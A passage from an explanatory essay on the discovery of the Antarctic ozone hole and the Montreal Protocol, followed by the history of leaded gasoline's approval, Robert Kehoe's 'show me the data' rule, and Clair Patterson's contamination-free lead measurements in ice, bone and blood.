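They could see the decline because they had measured ozone for many years. Shigeru Chubachi made a special series of measurements at Japan's Syowa station from February 1982 to January 1983 and found unusually low ozone in the spring, but the series was too short to show that ozone had been falling for years. He presented the result at a conference in Greece in 1984, but it attracted little notice. In another comment beneath Schmidt's article, Martin Heimann wrote that people at the conference told Chubachi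 to check his calibration.

### Did NASA's software throw the ozone hole away?

NASA's software did not delete the low ozone readings over Antarctica, and the NASA team noticed them about a year before the British paper came out. In the popular version of the story, which is partly true, the software automatically discarded the readings, and NASA discovered the hole in its old data only after the British had published. Gavin Schmidt had often told it this way before he looked into what happened.

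To estimate ozone, a satellite measures the ultraviolet sunlight that the atmosphere scatters back to space, and a program calculates how much ozone would account for it. The program needs a reasonable first guess about how ozone varies with height. NASA's version used 21 standard profiles, with total ozone ranging from 200 to 650 Dobson units. Results far outside that range were unreliable, so the program flagged any value below 180.

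According to Bhartia and McPeters, processing ran about nine months behind, and the team did not reach the data for October 1983 until June 1984 (Schmidt gives August). They write that the team found the problem within hours and analysed it within days. The team first suspected the ageing satellite, which had been designed to last one year, but soon ruled that out. It then looked for ground measurements to compare with the satellite data.

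The South Pole station had a trusted instrument of the same type as Halley's, and its published values for that October were about 300 units, which was normal for the season and roughly twice the satellite's figure. But the South Pole values were incorrect because someone had read the wrong channels, and the scientists responsible retracted them in 1986. Halley's readings would have supported the satellite's figure, but the British had not sent them to the international data centre in Canada, so they were missing from the books that NASA consulted.

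In October 1984 the South Pole station sent new measurements directly to NASA, and these matched the satellite data. That December the NASA team submitted an abstract for a conference in Prague the following August. Farman's group sent its paper to *Nature* the same month, and the paper was in print by May 1985.

The two groups had nearly made contact more than a year earlier. On 10 October 1983 Shanklin wrote to NASA's Wallops centre in Virginia about ozone values of around 200 units at Halley. He asked whether satellite data could confirm them and whether the 1982 eruption of El Chichón in Mexico might be responsible. Wallops measured ozone with balloons and rockets, but NASA's Goddard centre in Maryland ran the satellite instruments. An official replied in November that he had passed the letter to a colleague at Wallops, and there is no record that it went any further. Shanklin later said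 he had also asked the centre that coordinated satellite comparisons and had received no answer. Goddard could not have confirmed his figures in 1983 anyway, because it had not yet processed the data.

Bhartia and McPeters are defending their own team, and Farman remembered events differently. In an oral history interview that a reader quotes beneath Schmidt's article, he said that the software flagged about 70 percent of the October data and that nobody was looking. He also thought that NASA knew about his results by around January 1985. Even if he was right about the date, the abstract was earlier, so it is good evidence that the NASA team found the low values independently.

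In this case the harm was measured but misjudged, though only for some months. The satellite recorded the loss and the flags drew the team's attention to it, but a faulty reading from a trusted station made them doubt it. Bhartia and McPeters conclude that satellites need accurate measurements from the ground and from balloons to check them. Schmidt puts more weight on poor communication between groups that each had part of the evidence. He also thinks one of the other groups would soon have published if Farman had not.

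### The treaty

At the Prague conference in August 1985, the NASA team showed its first map of the hole, which covered all of Antarctica. Rowland passed an image to the *New York Times*, which printed it in November. Scientists still disagreed about the cause. Some thought ozone-poor air was rising from below, and others suspected the eleven-year solar cycle. Shanklin points out that the Halley record should have ruled out the solar cycle at once, because it covered more than one cycle. In August and September 1987, NASA flew aircraft into the hole from southern Chile and found that ozone dropped sharply where chlorine monoxide rose. Schmidt regards this campaign as the definitive evidence that chlorine was the cause.

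Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before the results of those flights were out. It required industrial countries to halve their production and use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned the cut into a phase-out, which rich countries had to complete by 1996. Negotiations had begun before anyone knew about the hole, and Bhartia and McPeters say its discovery arguably had no direct influence on the signing. But they have no doubt that it helped persuade the public and policymakers to accept the phase-out.

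Every country has since ratified the treaty. According to the UN's Ozone Secretariat, these countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. At a meeting in Kigali in November 2026, they agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029 to help developing countries comply, just under half of it carried over from earlier funding.

### Is the ozone layer recovering?

Measurements from the last two Antarctic springs seem to conflict. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to the UN's weather agency, WMO (2026). At its worst, on 29 September, the layer was missing 36.7 million tonnes of ozone, compared with an average maximum of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, according to the US agency NOAA (2026), which announced the result with NASA. The hole covered an average of 25 million square kilometres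 between 7 September and 13 October, more than twice the area of the United States. On 18 September it reached 27.1 million square kilometres, about 90 percent of the record set in 2000.

Weather accounts for most of the difference. The amount of chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere changes little from one year to the next, but the ring of winds that isolates Antarctic air can vary a lot. Large-scale waves that rise from the lower atmosphere usually disturb this ring. In August and September 2026 these waves were especially weak, so the ring stayed wide and strong and enclosed a larger area of very cold air.

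NOAA and NASA still expect the ozone layer to recover later this century. Their best evidence is the decline in ozone-depleting substances. Since about 2000, levels of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen roughly a third of the way back to where they were before the hole appeared, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The remaining excess is enough to produce a very large hole in a cold year. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimates that the 2026 hole would have been around 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the chemicals had stayed at their 2000 levels.

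Newman also points out that the hole has been forming later in the season in recent years, as expected if there is less chlorine to destroy the ozone, though WMO describes a relatively early start in 2025. The 2026 hole was also shallower than the worst ones. CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026) reports that the lowest value over the South Pole was 105 Dobson units, compared with a record low of 92 in October 2006. A minimum at one station is weak evidence on its own, because it also depends on the weather.

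If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. These dates come from the 2022 edition of the assessment that WMO and the UN Environment Programme sponsor every four years. Recovery may take longer because CFCs and related gases leak from factories that use them as raw materials. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) calculate that these leaks could delay recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years, as Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports.

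The next edition, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), already has an executive summary, and the full report is due at the end of the year. It covers CFCs and their substitutes, and also what would happen to ozone if governments tried to cool the planet by injecting particles into the stratosphere. Chemists are studying that effect before anyone has tried this on a large scale.

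## What was known about leaded gasoline when it was declared safe?

In October 1922, a few months before leaded gasoline went on sale, the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that it could become "a serious menace to the public health". He expected lead oxide dust from exhaust to hang low in the air over busy streets. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) describes what followed. The Assistant Surgeon General wanted experiments, but the head of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year and that ordinary use of the fuel "should show whether there is a risk to man". He proposed to rely on industry for data. The Surgeon General then asked the chairman of the chemical company Du Pont whether the fuel endangered the public. Midgley replied that the companies had considered the question very seriously but had no experimental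 data. He was still confident that the average street would be almost free of lead.

### Was there an alternative to lead?

Midgley told chemists in April 1925 that tetraethyl lead was the only material known to science that could stop knock and serve the general public economically. Taken literally, this was false, and he had good reason to know it. *The Secret History of Lead*, a sharply critical history by the journalist Kitman (2000), reports that in October 1921 Midgley drove a high-compression car from Dayton to a meeting of engineers in Indianapolis on gasoline with 30 percent alcohol, and praised alcohol's "tremendous advantages".

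Kettering also acknowledged that alcohols and some other fuels allowed high compression without knock. He was speaking at a conference that the Surgeon General called in Washington on 20 May 1925, recorded verbatim in the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference to Determine Whether or Not There Is a Public Health Question* (1925). One substitute already on the market was benzol, a liquid consisting mostly of benzene. Frank Howard of Standard Oil of New Jersey told the conference that benzol blends had made up 70 percent of the motor fuel used in Baltimore in 1923. He raised this as an example of another cumulative poison that drivers already used. Baltimore's health official replied that the city had not investigated the effects.

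The companies had a better case on quantity and cost. By Kettering's figures, about a thirteenth of 1 percent of tetraethyl lead prevented knock as well as 2 percent aniline, 3 percent iodine or 40 percent benzol. He expected Americans to burn 15 billion gallons of gasoline the following year, and a 30 percent alcohol blend would have required 4.5 billion gallons of alcohol. Enough lead to treat a gallon cost a penny. Lead was also profitable. In 1923 Midgley estimated earnings of $36 million a year from a fifth of the market (Kovarik 2005, *Ethyl*). The companies presented lead as the only way to prevent knock, when it was the cheapest and most convenient of several.

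### The deaths of 1924

The five deaths in New Jersey in October 1924 happened at Standard Oil's new plant at Bayway. Workers had to open the reaction vessels between batches, and they squeezed half-molten lead through grates with shovels and boots while breathing the vapour. Du Pont engineers who visited in September had judged the precautions "grossly inadequate". Of the 49 people who worked in the unit, 40 died or fell severely ill.

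Workers had already died at a General Motors plant in Dayton and at Du Pont's plant in Deepwater, New Jersey. Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau, a group that investigated industrial disease, counted 11 deaths and 149 poisonings in all. *The Ethyl conflict & the media* (Kovarik, 1994) puts the deaths at 17 or more. Du Pont kept some cases out of the local newspaper, which may explain part of the difference.

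Midgley told the conference that managers at Dayton had watched carefully for the usual signs of chronic lead poisoning. He said this was "quite deceptive" because those signs appeared only after a man was seriously poisoned. The managers had chosen these signs from experience with other lead compounds, and they were the wrong ones to watch for with tetraethyl lead.

New York City, Philadelphia and other places banned leaded gasoline after the deaths at Bayway. The companies were right that those deaths did not settle whether the gasoline endangered the public, because drivers bought the additive heavily diluted and the engine burned nearly all of it to ordinary lead compounds. But David Edsall, dean of Harvard's school of public health, argued that if the exhaust contained ordinary lead, then a century of experience with lead dust in factories applied to it directly.

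### Who paid for the animal study?

General Motors paid the US Bureau of Mines to study the exhaust, beginning in September 1923. At first the Bureau was fairly free to publish its final conclusions, but in June 1924 the company obtained the right to comment on manuscripts before publication. Two months later the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil had set up to sell the additive, asked for "comment, criticism, and approval", and the Bureau agreed. Rosner and Markowitz also found that Bureau officials left the word "lead" out of their own letters in case the press saw them.

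R. R. Sayers, who later led the Bureau's tests of CFC-12, ran the study. Over about eight months his team exposed monkeys, dogs, rabbits, guinea pigs and pigeons to diluted exhaust 188 times. The animals grew normally, and chemical analysis found no stored lead. The Bureau released these results on 31 October 1924, the day after the fifth Bayway victim died, and the *New York Times* reported that there was no peril to the public.

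The team then put five times the normal amount of lead in the fuel. None of the animals looked ill, but some of each species had stored lead among those with the longer daily exposures. After six months, the dust on the chamber floor was 10.5 percent lead. Sayers presented these findings at the 1925 conference.

Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale and an expert on exhaust gas, thought the test conditions were too mild. Sayers's team had limited how much exhaust the animals breathed to avoid killing them with carbon monoxide. Henderson had measured the air in garages and calculated that a mechanic could breathe three or four times as much exhaust as the animals did.

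Sayers reported the unfavourable results, and company funding did not make the findings false. But because Ethyl could block publication, outsiders could not know whether it would have let the Bureau publish clear evidence of harm. Alice Hamilton therefore asked for a study by a public body beyond suspicion.

### What the critics predicted and what they could show

Henderson's first public warning was mistaken. After Bayway he told newspapers that a faulty car on Fifth Avenue could cause mania among passers-by. He said this because General Motors had once told him it planned for cars to carry undiluted tetraethyl lead in a second tank. He corrected himself within days, and from then on warned that people who breathed fine dust from cars every day would develop "chronic lead poisoning on a large scale".

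At the conference he supported this with a calculation. He used the known amount of carbon monoxide in city air to work out how much lead an engine would emit along with it. A man who spent ten hours a day on a busy street would inhale about half a milligram of lead, and by an estimate Henderson cited, one milligram a day would almost certainly cause distinct poisoning. For the half-milligram figure, he assumed that all the lead left the car and stayed in the air. In Sayers's chamber only about 28 percent did, which would reduce the dose to 0.14 milligrams.

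Joseph Aub, who studied lead at Harvard, calculated that if all American gasoline contained tetraethyl lead, cars would scatter about 50,000 tons of lead over the country each year. He was not certain that this would poison anyone, but before sales resumed he wanted proof that it would not. Hamilton stressed that lead is a slow, cumulative poison that rarely produces striking symptoms, and she urged the industry to find something else.

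The critics had no cases to show, and nobody had compared people who lived beside heavy traffic with people who did not. The health officers who had looked for victims had found none. Henry Vaughan, Detroit's health commissioner, reported interviews with 170 men who had handled the fluid or the gasoline for 11 months on average. Most had spilled it on themselves, and none had suffered more than passing irritation. Emery Hayhurst, later one of the planners of the CFC-12 study, had written to health officials in 13 Ohio cities, and the 11 who replied knew of no illness. He did not mention that he was also a consultant to Ethyl, which Rosner and Markowitz learned from his letters.

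Henderson answered that not one good doctor in a thousand would recognise mild poisoning from inhaled lead. Haven Emerson, professor of public health at Columbia University, said the task was to distinguish health from "something a little less than good health", which people seldom complain about. No one else at the conference came closer to describing the harm that investigators later proved in children. The critics mostly expected adults to develop illnesses that a specialist could diagnose.

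### The committee's study of drivers and garage workers

Ethyl had suspended sales on 5 May 1925. The conference asked the Surgeon General to appoint seven experts, to pay for their study entirely from public funds and to have an answer by the following January if possible. The panel included critics such as Edsall and Reid Hunt of Harvard. Hunt had privately warned General Motors about the additive. Clark, who had sent the warning of 1922, helped run the chemical analyses.

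The U.S. Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926) reports that the committee's investigators examined 252 men, most of them in Dayton and Cincinnati, where leaded gasoline had been in use longest. One physician took each man's work history and gave him a random number. The other physicians and the laboratories saw only the number, so they could not know which fuel he had used. The investigators concentrated on three measures: lead in the faeces; "stippled" red blood cells, whose specks can be a sign of absorbed lead; and the strength of the forearm muscles, which lead poisoning can paralyse.

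| Group | Men | Exposure | Lead in faeces | Stippled cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | Drivers, ordinary gasoline | Low | 12% of men |
| B | 77 | Drivers, leaded gasoline | Same as A | 12% of men |
| C | 21 | Garage and filling-station workers, ordinary gasoline | Slightly higher than A | More than A |
| D | 57 | Garage and filling-station workers, leaded gasoline | Higher than C | More than C |
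| E | 61 | Workers in two factories with heavy lead dust | Far higher | Over 90% of men |

The strength test showed almost nothing. The physicians found clear symptoms of lead poisoning in group E but no decisive sign of it in the men who worked with leaded gasoline. The committee concluded that garage workers were probably storing a little lead from the fuel in their bodies, but that there were at present "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded gasoline, provided that the states regulated it. A second conference, which Hamilton and Burnham attended, accepted the report unanimously in January 1926.

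For its time this was a careful study, and the blind examination was better than anything either side had produced before. But the investigators examined only adult men fit enough to work, and the physicians asked about memory, drowsiness and insomnia but did not test memory. The results from Group E showed that the methods could detect heavy exposure, but not that they could detect the effects of light exposure. The groups were also small. Even if none of 77 drivers is poisoned, the true rate could be nearly 4 percent, by the same calculation as for the guinea pigs that breathed CFC-12. Burnham had counted more than 760,000 American drivers, garage hands and filling-station workers, and 4 percent of them is about 30,000 people.

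A larger problem was that few cars used leaded gasoline at the time. It had never made up more than 5 percent of sales in either city, so the men in group B breathed exhaust from their own cars in streets where nearly every other car burned ordinary gasoline. By the end of the 1930s, leaded gasoline had about 80 percent of the national market, and Americans were driving more. No study done in 1925 could have measured what would happen to people once almost every car emitted lead.

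The committee knew this, and its report warned that wider use might create very different conditions and that even slight storage of lead in the body might eventually cause poisoning or "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character". It wrote that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for money. The Public Health Service then proposed regulations that included some long-term monitoring. At least 40 of the men who mixed the additive into gasoline would have regular examinations, and the results would go to the Surgeon General. The proposal included nothing similar for drivers or the general public.

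### Kehoe's rule

Robert Kehoe, the physician who looked after Ethyl's workers, gave the companies their most durable argument. He told the 1925 conference that the company would stop selling the fuel at once if anyone showed an actual hazard from it or its exhaust, but that nobody should discard so valuable a product "on the basis of opinions". Historians later called this position, that sales should continue until someone demonstrates harm, the Kehoe paradigm.

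There was a reasonable case for allowing leaded gasoline to be sold without proof that it was harmless. Nobody can prove that a product is harmless in every respect, so requiring such proof would keep almost everything off the market. Some opinions about lead had also been wrong. Henderson had misjudged the danger on Fifth Avenue, and five doctors in Indiana had diagnosed acute lead poisoning in a man who turned out to have syphilitic meningitis. Leaded gasoline allowed higher engine compression, which was expected to save a great deal of fuel when many people feared that oil would run out. Ethyl had also acted on demonstrated dangers before. After Bayway, it withdrew about 17,000 small devices that let filling-station attendants handle the concentrated fluid.

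Over the following decades, in research that Ethyl largely paid for, Kehoe also argued that lead is harmful only above a threshold. He said that everyone takes in some lead with food and water, which he regarded as natural, and that the body excretes it, so the amount in the body levels off if intake is steady. He put the threshold for poisoning at about 80 µg/dL of blood. Since most people were far below this level, he concluded that the lead from gasoline was not harming them. This kind of argument is reasonable, because many poisons do have a dose below which they do no detectable damage.

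Kehoe counted only recognisable illness, such as colic or paralysis, as lead poisoning, and his threshold of 80 µg/dL marked the blood lead level below which physicians did not see it. The threshold could not rule out smaller effects at lower levels, because he had not looked for them, and later research found them well below 80. It also discouraged others from looking, since a child with 40 µg/dL counted as healthy and there seemed to be no reason to test that child's intelligence.

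The rule was similarly flawed because it required evidence of harm but obliged nobody to collect any. As long as no one studied the public, the lack of evidence counted in the product's favour. Kitman writes that the companies behind leaded gasoline financed and controlled all the research on its health effects for more than four decades. Under the law, the Surgeon General could investigate and advise but could not stop the sale of a dangerous fuel. Henderson pointed out that the government would have had that power if gasoline had been a food.

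Emerson wanted the opposite rule, under which no possibly dangerous chemical would go on sale until someone had shown beyond doubt that it was harmless. Nobody could meet that standard if it were applied strictly, but regulators had good reason to demand much stronger evidence of safety than two years' experience with 134 men who used or handled the fuel. Wrongly delaying leaded gasoline would make motorists wait some years for better engines or pay more for another fuel, while wrongly allowing it would let lead accumulate in streets and bodies across the country, and nobody could collect it again.

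### Was the harm unmeasured, or were the warnings set aside?

Before leaded gasoline went on sale, critics had warned that lead from exhaust would settle as dust and be inhaled, and the committee measured part of this process. Nobody had proposed testing children's intelligence, but a study in 1925 would probably have found no loss anyway, because so little gasoline was leaded that children had hardly breathed its exhaust.

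The committee's call for continued study was the most important warning of the period, and the failure to heed it is the hardest to excuse, because it came from the same experts who had allowed the fuel back on the market and could be followed without predicting what the harm would be. In 1959, when Ethyl wanted to put more lead in each gallon, another Public Health Service committee regretted that the Service had never carried out the studies recommended in 1926.

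## How did contaminated laboratories make lead pollution look natural?

Robert Kehoe's defence of leaded gasoline depended on the claim that people had always carried about as much lead in their bodies as Americans did. If so, exhaust added only a little to an amount that the body could already handle. To find the natural level, Kehoe twice looked for people whom industrial lead had not reached.

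### Kehoe's comparison groups

The first group consisted of workers at the General Motors plant in Dayton who did not handle tetraethyl lead. Kehoe found lead in them too, and concluded that it was a "normal" part of the human body. When critics objected that the whole plant was contaminated, he went to a farming village outside Mexico City. He measured lead in the soil, water, food and dishes, and in the villagers' blood, urine and faeces, and again found it in everyone. But Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, points out that the villagers cooked in and ate from lead-glazed pottery, a well-known source of lead in food.

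Kehoe had reported the pottery himself, and he answered that each household owned only a few glazed pieces, which years of heat and fat had sealed. The area also had no mines, factories or water pipes. These were reasonable points, but he was guessing when he said that the pots added little lead. His figures also did not show that American exposure was natural. He estimated that the village men took in 100 to 150 micrograms of lead a day, about a third of what a typical American diet contained in the 1960s.

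Few people could check Robert Kehoe's work. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) reports that the lead industry built and equipped his laboratory and paid his salary, apart from one dollar a year from the University of Cincinnati. Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had set out to date rocks, made the first effective challenge to Kehoe's work.

### Patterson's wrong answers

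Clair Patterson learned to use mass spectrometers, instruments that separate atoms by mass, while working on the atomic bomb at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. After the war he went to the University of Chicago, where the chemist Harrison Brown asked him and another student, George Tilton, to date zircons. These tiny crystals contain uranium but almost no lead when they form. The uranium then slowly decays to lead at a known rate, so the amount of lead shows the crystal's age:

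lead-206 = uranium-238 × (e^(λt) − 1)

Here t is the age in years and λ is the fraction of the uranium that decays each year, about 1.55 × 10⁻¹⁰. A billion-year-old zircon should contain about 17 atoms of lead-206 for every 100 atoms of uranium-238 still in it.

The two students practised on a granite whose age they knew. Tilton measured the uranium, and they calculated how much lead there should be, but Patterson kept finding more. In a 1995 interview for the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), he recalled that the extra lead came from everything he used, including sources that nobody had considered. Even a visitor's hair could contaminate a clean laboratory.

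Finding each source took years, because any test of a suspected source was itself contaminated with lead. Patterson had to solve simultaneous equations to separate the source's lead from the lead added during the test. One way is to analyse different amounts of the same material. Suppose 10 grams give a reading of 12 nanograms of lead and 20 grams give 14. The extra 10 grams added 2 nanograms, so every 10 grams of the material contains 2 nanograms, and the remaining 10 nanograms in each reading came from the laboratory.

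Patterson noticed the problem because he knew the right answer in advance. A chemist who measured lead in blood or food had no such check, so a reading that was too high looked correct.

Patterson moved to Caltech in 1952 and used his methods to date the Earth. The Earth's lead is a mixture of the lead present when the planet formed and the lead that uranium has produced since. Iron meteorites contain almost no uranium, so they preserve the original lead. Patterson used this to calculate an age of 4.5 billion years in 1953 and refined it to 4.55 billion in 1956, according to Physics Today's *Clair Patterson*.

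Patterson then measured lead in the oceans. Surface water contained far more lead than deep water, while barium, a related metal with little industrial use, showed the opposite pattern. The lead was distributed like the radioactive fallout from bomb tests, which suggested that it too had arrived recently from the air. Patterson described this work in the magazine *Scientist and Citizen* in April 1968. The Lead Industries Association, the industry's trade body, sent its directors a copy of the issue and complained that it was misleading (*"Scientist and Citizen" Publication Report on Lead Intoxication and LIA's Reaction*, 1968).

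### How a clean laboratory works

Contamination comes from the air, the chemicals, the equipment and the analyst. In 1976, Murphy described how chemists at the US National Bureau of Standards dealt with the first two. They used filters that remove 99.97 percent of particles 0.3 micrometres across, which reduced lead in the air from 0.4 micrograms per cubic metre in an ordinary laboratory to 0.0002 in a clean room. They purified water and acids by warming the surface with infrared lamps, so that the liquid evaporated without boiling and condensed on a cold tube. This cut the lead in the Bureau's distilled water to less than a tenth of its previous level.

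Patterson's laboratory went further. Ng (1982), in *Ancient Arctic Ice Does Not Contain Large Excesses of Natural Lead*, a thesis that Patterson supervised, describes how she and a second operator prepared samples of polar ice:

1. They worked in a room with filtered air at slightly raised pressure, so that air leaked out and not in.
2. They rinsed each plastic sheet with chloroform and soaked it for a day in strong nitric acid, two days in dilute acid and two more in very dilute, purified acid. Then they rinsed it three times with purified water.
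3. They wore clean gowns, a large acid-washed plastic bag with an opening for the face, and two layers of gloves. They threw away an outer glove as soon as it touched anything but ice.
4. They ran blanks, which means that they carried out each step without a real sample and measured the lead that the step added.

To measure contamination from the cutting, Ng froze purified water into artificial ice cores and chiselled them like the real ones. Cutting a 150-gram sample added about 250 picograms (trillionths of a gram) of lead. In the cleanest samples, from the centres of the cores, the whole procedure accounted for about 160 of the roughly 400 picograms found.

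Her group measured the lead by isotope dilution. The analyst adds a known amount of nearly pure lead-208, lets it mix with the sample's lead and measures the ratio of lead-208 to lead-207. The more lead the sample contains, the less the added atoms change the ratio. The method is very accurate, but it measures all the lead present and cannot show how much came from the ice and how much fell off the analyst's sleeve.

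### The arithmetic of contamination

For any sample:

measured value = true value + contamination

Suppose that old snow contains 1 part of lead per trillion and new snow contains 200. If handling adds 50 parts to each sample, the chemist measures 51 and 250, and new snow seems to contain about five times as much lead as old snow instead of 200 times as much. If handling adds 5,000, the chemist measures 5,001 and 5,200, a ratio of 1.04, and will probably report that lead levels have not changed.

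The same amount of contamination barely changes the lead measurement of a dirty sample but hides the true value of a clean one. This makes pollution look natural because most of the error is in the baseline.

Subtracting the blank helps only if the blank is steady. In Murphy's example, a blank of 10 nanograms varies by 5 either way, so the result for a 10-nanogram sample is uncertain by 50 percent. In the snow example, a blank of 5,000 that varied by a tenth, or 500, would hide the difference of 199.

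Chemists also made this kind of error with blood. Murphy describes a test in which seven laboratories measured the lead in pig's blood that contained 30 nanograms per gram, and got results 30 to 450 percent too high. The same laboratories were more accurate with a simple solution that contained about five times as much lead and needed no chemical preparation.

A polluted comparison group causes a different problem, because even a perfect laboratory would have found lead in Kehoe's Dayton workers. Needleman blames both problems for Kehoe's mistake, and it is hard to tell which mattered more. Patterson himself accepted 25 µg/dL as the average American blood lead level. The laboratories' errors with pig's blood ranged from about 1 to 14 µg/dL, so similar errors could account for a small part of such a reading or more than half of it. Laboratory contamination distorted measurements more in samples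 that contained very little lead, such as old ice and fresh fish, which could have shown natural levels.

### Patterson's estimate of natural lead

In 1965 the *Archives of Environmental Health* invited Patterson to write an editorial on lead. He sent a long article instead, "Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man". Kehoe, who reviewed it for the journal, called him "woefully ignorant" of the field but recommended publication, so that readers could see the article's faults.

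Patterson argued that people had confused "normal" with "natural". A level of lead could be typical of Americans without being natural or harmless. He had no direct measurements of people from before the age of metals, so he estimated how much lead people would contain if nobody had mined it. He based this estimate on how common lead and chemically related metals, such as calcium, strontium and barium, are in the environment and in the body.

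The table combines his figures from Caltech's *Lead*, a summary published in October 1965, with those from his 1968 article.

| | Natural (estimated) | United States, 1960s |
|---|---|---|
| Lead in food | 0.01 parts per million | 0.2 parts per million |
| Lead in air | 0.0005 µg per cubic metre | 1.3 µg per cubic metre in cities |
| Lead absorbed each day | About 1 µg | 21 to 41 µg |
| Lead in the whole body | 2 milligrams | 200 milligrams |
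| Lead in blood | 0.25 µg/dL | 25 µg/dL |

The body absorbs a larger share of the lead it inhales than of the lead in food. Americans took in about 400 micrograms a day with food and absorbed 5 percent of it, or 20 micrograms. A city dweller inhaled 26 micrograms a day and absorbed 40 percent of it, or about 10 micrograms.

These estimates were rough. The estimated rise was 20- to 40-fold for absorption and 100-fold for the amount in the body, although the two should be similar if the body stores a fixed share of what it absorbs. Patterson assumed that blood lead had risen as much as body lead, so his natural blood level was not an independent finding. He conceded that such estimates "cannot carry the weight of direct observation".

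### The objections and the Senate hearings

Kehoe argued that most lead came from food, so controlling lead in the air would not remove the main source. Leonard Goldwater and Walter Hoover suggested that a decline in lead from pipes, paint and insecticides had offset any increase from gasoline. Patterson replied to both arguments that the body absorbs a much larger share of inhaled lead than of lead in food. In 1967, John Goldsmith and Alfred Hexter of the California health department supported him by showing, partly with data from Kehoe, that blood lead rose predictably with lead in the air.

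Kehoe also doubted Patterson's figure for smokers, because most of the lead in tobacco stays in the ash. This criticism may have been fair, but it made little difference to the conclusion, because by Patterson's figures a city dweller who did not smoke still absorbed about 30 times the natural amount.

The two men also disagreed about what the extra lead did. Kehoe believed the body had adapted to it and nobody was poisoned below his threshold. Patterson answered that a few thousand years was too short for people to evolve a defence, and that the effects of a poison increase gradually with the dose. These were good reasons to suspect harm at ordinary levels, but Patterson had not measured any harm. He went beyond his evidence when he wrote that the average American was suffering "severe, chronic lead insult".

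In June 1966 both men testified before Edmund Muskie's Senate subcommittee on pollution. Kehoe said there was "not the slightest evidence" that drivers or traffic policemen took in more lead from the air than they had in 1937. Muskie asked whether other doctors agreed that lead did no harm below the level of poisoning. Kehoe doubted that many were as certain as he was, but said he had "more experience in this field than anyone else alive."

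He also said that lead in Cincinnati's air had fallen since the Second World War, despite the growth in traffic, because the city burned better coal. Needleman notes that the early samples came from industrial sites more often than later ones, which may explain the decline. Patterson, who testified a week later, cited figures from a separate national network that showed an increase in Cincinnati.

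Muskie asked Patterson whether it made sense to distinguish natural lead levels from typical ones, and Patterson replied, "Not if your purpose is to sell lead." Patterson also told the senators that natural processes moved about 10,000 tons of lead a year, while industry released millions of tons.

He also compared blood lead in cities, about 17 µg/dL, with blood lead in the countryside, 11 µg/dL. The difference supported his point about air, but it also shows how a polluted comparison group can mislead. City dwellers had only about one and a half times as much lead as country people, but he estimated that country people had more than 40 times the natural level.

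Patterson later wrote to Needleman that men from the Ethyl Corporation had visited him and tried to buy him with research money. He then lost long-standing contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute. Needleman admired Patterson and relied on his account, so the losses do not prove that the company retaliated. In 1970 the National Academy of Sciences left Patterson off a committee on lead in the air, while Kehoe served as a consultant. A second committee included Patterson, and its 1980 report has a chapter in which he dissents.

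### The record in the ice

Snow that falls on a polar ice sheet carries lead down from the air and is buried under the next year's snow, so old layers could show directly how much lead was in the air before industry. When Patterson first tried to measure this in 1964, he again could not rule out contamination. He and Masayo Murozumi melted about 100 gallons of snow for each of seven samples at Camp Century, an American base in Greenland. One sample of recent snow, which the team towed back behind a gasoline vehicle, contained 2,500 parts of lead per trillion. Another, which they fetched on foot from a different place, contained 700. In *Concentration of Common Lead in Greenland Snow*, Murozumi and Patterson could not tell whether the vehicle had contaminated the first sample, and they also suspected their plastic drums.

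For the next expeditions, in 1965 and 1966, Patterson chose sites far upwind of any camp. Workers in plastic suits cut the ice with acid-cleaned steel tools and melted it in laboratories lined with plastic. It took four years and about 400 analyses to produce a graph of lead in Greenland snow with only 16 points. Murozumi, Tsaihwa Chow and Patterson published the full results in 1969. Ice from about 800 BC contained less than 1 part of lead per trillion. Snow from the 1750s contained 11 parts per trillion, and snow from 1964–65 contained 210. Sea salt and dust did not increase, so dirtier snow alone did not explain the rise in lead.

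Other evidence connected some of this lead with gasoline. Lead from different ores has different proportions of isotopes. In snow on the American West Coast, the ratio of lead-206 to lead-207 was 1.144, almost the same as the 1.145 in gasoline from there. The ratio in old sediment from the nearby ocean floor was 1.197.

Another research group disagreed. In two studies in the 1970s, it measured averages of 45 and 70 parts per trillion in Greenland ice from before 1910 and found no increase over the previous seven centuries. The group concluded that much of the lead was natural and probably came from volcanoes. Its results implied that lead had increased about fivefold, not several hundredfold. Contamination of about 50 parts per trillion would produce the same result, as in the snow example.

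Ng, who worked in Patterson's laboratory, tested this explanation by chiselling ice cores away in layers about 4 millimetres thick. In a Greenland core of ice around 5,000 years old, the lead concentration fell from about a million parts per trillion at the surface to about 1.5 at the centre. Volcanic lead would not have collected on the outside of a drill core. Even the value at the centre was an upper limit, because the concentration was still falling towards the middle of the core. Ng did not use the same cores as the other group, so she did not prove that the other group's samples were contaminated, but she showed that lead could penetrate deep into a core that looked clean.

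### Bones, tuna and blood

In 1979, Jonathon Ericson, Patterson and a colleague measured lead in the bones of Peruvians who had lived 1,800 years earlier in an unpolluted place. Typical modern Americans had about 500 times as much lead in their skeletons. Buried bone can take up lead from soil, but that would have made the ancient Peruvians look more exposed than they were.

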